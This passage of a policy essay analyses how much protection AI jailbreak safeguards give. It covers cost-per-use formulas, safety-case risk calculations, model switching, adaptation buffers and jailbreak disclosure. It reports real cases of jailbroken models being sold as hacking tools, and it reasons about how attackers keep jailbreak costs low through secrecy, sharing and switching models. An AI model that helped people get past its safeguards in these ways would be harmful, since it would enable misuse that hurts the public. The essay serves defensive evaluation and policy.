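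Such a project also takes more than answers from a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week randomised trial in which novices carried out biology tasks in a physical laboratory. Between weeks two and eight, the participants with AI models became less confident that the models were helping, which the paper attributes to the models' limitations. On one of the tasks, heavier use did not predict success. For projects like this, the difficulty of the laboratory work may have protected the public more than the time needed to jailbreak a model did, though newer models may be better at teaching practical skills.

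A stronger reply to the objection is that searching for a jailbreak attracts attention. Entrants in the bounty for Anthropic's final design made about 114 attempts an hour, or about 800 in seven hours at that pace. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of leading to a ban, the attacker would lose four accounts on average and have only about a 2% chance of losing none. If the developer checks customers' identities and replacing an account takes ten hours, four bans would add 40 hours to the original seven.

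The real penalty could be much smaller. Developers don't ban people for every blocked message, and one attack in He and colleagues' comparison needed only about four messages per request. The separate ban test that Clymer and colleagues propose would help. But they acknowledge that a red team can't use illegal methods to get around the identity checks, so experts would have to estimate the effect of those methods.

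### Sharing the cost of discovery

One person can find a jailbreak and let others use the result, but the reply about novices also depends on each attacker having to find one alone. In July, *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim had built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. The customers of such a tool may need no jailbreaking skill. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training its members in jailbreaking techniques.

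When many people share a jailbreak, the cost of each use is:

cost per use = *D* / *n* + *u*

Here *D* is the cost of discovering the jailbreak, *n* is the number of times people use it before the developer blocks it, and *u* is what each use costs in messages and accounts. Suppose an expert's time costs $200 an hour and each use costs $5. The table gives the result for five invented cases.

| Case | Discovery time | Uses per day | Days before the developer blocks it | Cost per use |
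|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 7 hours | 20 | 30 | $7.33 |
| Harder to find | 70 hours | 20 | 30 | $28.33 |
| Blocked quickly | 7 hours | 20 | 1 | $75.00 |
| Posted publicly | 7 hours | 2,000 | 1 | $5.70 |
| Kept secret | 7 hours | 2 | 300 | $7.33 |

Making the jailbreak ten times as hard to find roughly quadruples the cost per use. Blocking it after one day instead of 30 raises that cost about tenfold. Multiplying the discovery time by ten has the same effect in the formula as dividing the number of uses by ten, but the number of uses can vary much more. UK AISI's two jailbreak times differed by a factor of 42, whereas a jailbreak might last anywhere from a day to a year and have anywhere from two to two thousand users.

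Keeping a jailbreak secret can help an attacker as much as finding an easier one. A small group that tells nobody may be able to use its method for most of a year, and in the example it spends no more effort per use than the larger group whose jailbreak lasts a month. Although the developer blocks a publicly posted jailbreak within a day, thousands of people can use it first, so the effort per user is even lower.

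As more people share a jailbreak, the cost per use falls towards the $5 that each use costs anyway. Bans and identity checks can raise that $5, and sharing doesn't reduce their effect. At the starting point, raising the $5 to $50 would bring the cost per use to more than $52, while making the jailbreak ten times as hard to find would bring it to about $28.

Fast patching helps only if the patch stops more than the exact method the developer saw. Suppose the developer blocks a jailbreak every day, but an expert can adapt it each time in an hour. Keeping the jailbreak working for 30 days then takes 36 hours of expert time in total, and each use costs $17 instead of $75. This is a realistic concern, since UK AISI expected to find more jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 similar to those OpenAI had fixed. A developer that relies on fast patching should report how long testers took to find the second and third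 jailbreaks, as well as the first.

Daily patching could also make a jailbreak less useful to a real attacker than a test suggests. Clymer and colleagues point out that a novice building a weapon may benefit from only a few answers a day, because the novice spends the rest of the day on other work. The next update could block the jailbreak before the novice has learned much. A red team that finds the same jailbreak can go through its whole list of requests at once. To correct for this, the hypothetical developer in their paper updates the safeguards during the test after every three successful requests or after 24 hours, whichever comes first.

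A developer can't patch a jailbreak it doesn't know about. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer learns of jailbreaks through its classifiers, a bounty and the internet, and buys them on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. The prices in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* aren't market prices, so they don't show when the black-market price would fall that far.

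### From hours to added risk

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives a simple formula for the harm from one type of attack:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The harm that AI adds is the difference between the totals with and without AI. The formula doesn't include jailbreak hours, so requiring more of them reduces harm only if fewer people try as a result, or if those who try are less likely to succeed.

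Clymer and colleagues' *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* works out this link in detail. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is below a chosen limit. Theirs concerns novices, whom they define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The calculation has five steps:

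1. Red-teamers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The developer records how many each person has obtained over time, adds the penalties for bans, and fits a curve through the results.
2. Experts estimate how a novice's chance of success would grow over time with a model that has no safeguards.
3. The developer delays that growth by the time it takes to get past the safeguards.
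4. Experts estimate how long novices would persist before giving up.
5. The developer calculates the total risk and subtracts the risk that would exist without the model.

In the third step, *E*(*r*) is the time needed to get past the safeguards for *r* requests, and *Q* is the number of requests a novice would make per day without safeguards:

p_guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = p_unguarded(*r*/*Q*)

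If a novice makes two requests a day, 60 requests take 30 days. If getting past the safeguards for all 60 takes another five days, the novice reaches the same chance of success after 35 days instead of 30. A universal jailbreak causes most of its delay once, at the start, while needing a new narrow jailbreak for each request adds delay throughout the project. Narrow jailbreaks can therefore cause a longer total delay even if each one is quick to find.

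The fifth step combines these estimates:

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from each success. The integral averages the chance of success, *p*(*t*), over the lengths of time, *t*, that people persist, and *f*(*t*) describes how common each length is.

An invented example with only three lengths of time shows how the calculation works. In it, the chance of success with an unguarded model rises steadily between the times in the table, and people ignore the model if they would do better without it.

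| How long people persist | Attempts out of 100 | Chance of success without the model | With the unguarded model | If safeguards cost one working day | If safeguards cost two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0.5% | 2% | 1.95% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 10 | 5% | 10% | 9.96% | 8.2% |
| Expected successes per 100 attempts | | 0.65 | 1.60 | 1.58 | 0.97 |

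The unguarded model adds 0.95 expected successes per 100 attempts. Safeguards that delay everyone by a working day, about as long as UK AISI's experts needed, remove only about 2% of this added risk, while a two-month delay removes about two-thirds. In this example, the objection to seven hours is right unless novices need far longer than experts, or bans and patches add a lot of time.

The reduction in risk also depends on how long people persist. If 30 of the 100 people kept going for a year and only 10 stopped after three months, the same two-month delay would remove about 41% of the added risk instead of two-thirds. In this model, safeguards work best against people who would have given up soon anyway.

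Doubling the number of attempts or the damage from each success doubles the added risk, but it doesn't change the share of that risk that the safeguards remove. That share depends on how long people persist, how quickly their chance of success grows, and how long they need to get past the safeguards.

Of these inputs, only the time needed to get past the safeguards comes directly from a red-team test, and that test measures how long experts take. Nobody has measured how many people would attempt such an attack, how long they would persist, or how likely the whole attack would be to succeed. Clymer and colleagues rely on expert surveys for the first two and for the chance of success without AI. To estimate the chance of success with an unguarded model, experts also use tests of what the model can do. Studies of novices, such as Zhang and colleagues' and the laboratory trial, can improve that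 last estimate, but they cover individual tasks rather than a complete attack.

Similar models for cyberattacks have the same difficulty. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers nine cases, and current AI systems increased the estimated risk in seven of them. The increase came from different combinations of more attackers, more attempts, a higher chance of success and greater damage, and no single factor dominated. But the researchers advised against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

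Clymer and colleagues also modelled what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. In their simulation, the yearly risk took three months to exceed the limit, because attackers still had to finish their projects. A developer that fixed the problem or restricted access within one month would act in time. They assumed that a jailbroken model is as useful as an unguarded one. Zhu and colleagues likewise advise that safety cases should not count on jailbreaks weakening a model.

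Two other assumptions are less cautious. The simulation keeps the number of attempts constant after the jailbreak appears, although publicity might encourage more people to try. It also assumes that attacks take months. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works poorly if a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, or if the attack is over before the developer can respond, as may happen in cybersecurity. They call the simulation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

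The focus on novices leaves out groups that can afford to hire an expert. A jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours may delay such a group by only seven hours. Davies thinks developers are still a long way from stopping dedicated attackers.

### When another model will do

If one model refuses a request, a person can try another. FAR.AI expects attackers to keep switching models until they give up, attract attention or find one they can break. The effort that matters to them is the effort needed to break the easiest model that is capable enough for their project.

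Suppose models A and B are equally capable, but an expert needs 200 hours to jailbreak A and five to jailbreak B. Model C, which anyone can download, is six months behind them in capability and takes almost no effort to jailbreak. An attacker who needs only C's abilities will use C, and one who needs more will use B. Raising A's jailbreak time to 2,000 hours would hinder neither attacker. A's safeguards protect people only from harm that requires something A can do and B can't.

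The real market seems to look somewhat like this, since FAR.AI's estimated prices differed more than a hundredfold between the strongest and weakest models. A high score for the best model is evidence that other developers could do better, but it doesn't make the whole market safe.

An attacker who switches models may not know which one is weakest, and each failed attempt on another model creates a new chance of detection. Switching becomes easier and less risky as people publish comparisons and share jailbreaks.

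Downloadable models may also cause more harm than their abilities alone suggest. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* multiplies a model's expected harm by a number that depends on how people access the model. The number is 1 for a model open to the public through its developer's service, and lower if only approved users have access. It can be higher than 1 for a downloadable model, because people can copy the model, retrain it, remove its protections and build it into automated tools.

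Substitution also affects how a developer should read the result of Clymer and colleagues' calculation, which subtracts the risk that would exist without the new model. If a rival's equally capable model is easy to jailbreak, that risk is already high, so the new model may add very little risk even if its safeguards are poor. This may describe one release fairly, but if every developer reasons this way, none has much reason to improve its safeguards, and attackers still have poorly protected models to choose from.

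FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for safeguards, based on defences that some developers already use, and suggests that governments could require it for the AI models they buy. This would put pressure on the developers of the commercial models with the weakest safeguards, where making models harder to jailbreak would change attackers' options most. But it would do little about models that people have already downloaded.

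### What a delay is worth

Delaying attackers can reduce harm even if they eventually get a dangerous ability from some model. The UK AI Security Institute notes that the cost of building a model with any given ability has fallen quickly, so more and more developers can produce one. This will make it very difficult to ensure that every such model has good safeguards. But strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can delay the point at which misuse becomes cheap and easy. The institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders seeing an ability coming and attackers being able to use it.

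Helen Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why the buffer is temporary. An ability may at first require one of the world's largest computing clusters, but a couple of years later it can often run on a powerful gaming chip. Toner thinks trying to restrict such an ability forever would fail and require increasingly invasive controls. She would use the delay to prepare, for example by helping operators of power grids and other infrastructure improve their security, screening DNA orders, and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these as illustrations, not expert recommendations.

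UK AISI's December 2025 report estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and a downloadable model matches it in July. If someone finds a jailbreak of the closed model in the first week and shares it widely, defenders have about a week before attackers can use the ability. If jailbreaks stay rare, hard to find and short-lived until July, defenders have six months. Safeguards that would have held for six years give them no more time than that, because attackers can use the downloadable model from July.

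The value of the six months depends on what defenders can do in that time. It may be enough to fix a known software flaw, but building the capacity to make vaccines quickly would probably take longer. Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly, or if someone finds a way to greatly increase the danger of models that are already widely available. She also suggests forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, which gives defenders more time without making any model harder to jailbreak.

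*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly argues that preparing society is a crucial complement to limiting what AI systems can do. In Clymer and colleagues' calculation, such preparation reduces either the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage if it does. A vaccine stockpile, for instance, would reduce the harm from an attack whether or not the attacker had jailbroken a model.

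### Jailbreaks that nobody reports

Developers can patch a jailbreak quickly only if someone tells them about it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the people who find jailbreaks often have no good way to report them. They also object to the secret grading and to how much the confidentiality agreements cover. A researcher who reports a chemical or biological jailbreak through a bounty may be unable to warn the government, or another company whose model has the same weakness. Researchers may also face legal risk, because looking for harmful answers breaks the developers' usage rules and the usual legal protections for security research may not apply.

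Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers and has better contacts than most researchers. He and Barton-Cooper write that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are and decide when to fix the problems. They also tried the reporting buttons in Google's products and found that they could report individual answers but not describe a jailbreak method. They suspect that fear of lawsuits gives some companies a reason to ignore reports, since a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. The incentive exists, but they have no direct evidence that it explains any company's silence.

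They ask developers to make four changes now:

- Confidentiality agreements should let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, and warn governments and other affected companies.
- Developers should publish their criteria for a serious jailbreak, and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals.
- Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
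- Companies should regularly share jailbreaks and defences with one another.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually like an independent clearinghouse to receive and grade reports, notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and pay researchers from a fund supported by the developers. They base the idea on the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated the repair and disclosure of software flaws since 1988. FLARE-AI, a tool university researchers released in July 2026, already sends reports about AI systems into that center's process, though developers don't have to respond.

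A clearinghouse could greatly shorten the time a jailbreak keeps working on several companies' models. It would also hold a collection of working attacks, so a leak from it could be worse than a leak from any one company. The case for it depends on very good security and on developers fixing reported flaws quickly.

Unreported jailbreaks also make effort figures misleading. Suppose 20 skilled people spend 50 hours each on a model and find five universal jailbreaks, but four of the finders refuse to sign a confidentiality agreement and tell nobody. A developer that knows the total hours would calculate a rate of one jailbreak per 1,000 hours, when the true rate is one per 200. The figures can also understate the effort, because someone who has kept a jailbreak secret for months may submit it on the first day of a bounty, making it look as if it took minutes to find.

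Repair times can mislead in the same way. If someone finds a jailbreak on 1 March, a researcher reports it on 1 June and the developer fixes it on 2 June, the developer can accurately report a one-day repair, but attackers may have used the jailbreak for 93 days. If it cost them $1,400 to find and $5 each time they used it, 20 uses a day would bring the average cost to about $5.75 per use, compared with $75 if the jailbreak had worked for only one day.

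Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how serious they are and how long they take to fix. The hours each finder worked and the date of each jailbreak's first known use would also help anyone judging a model's protection.
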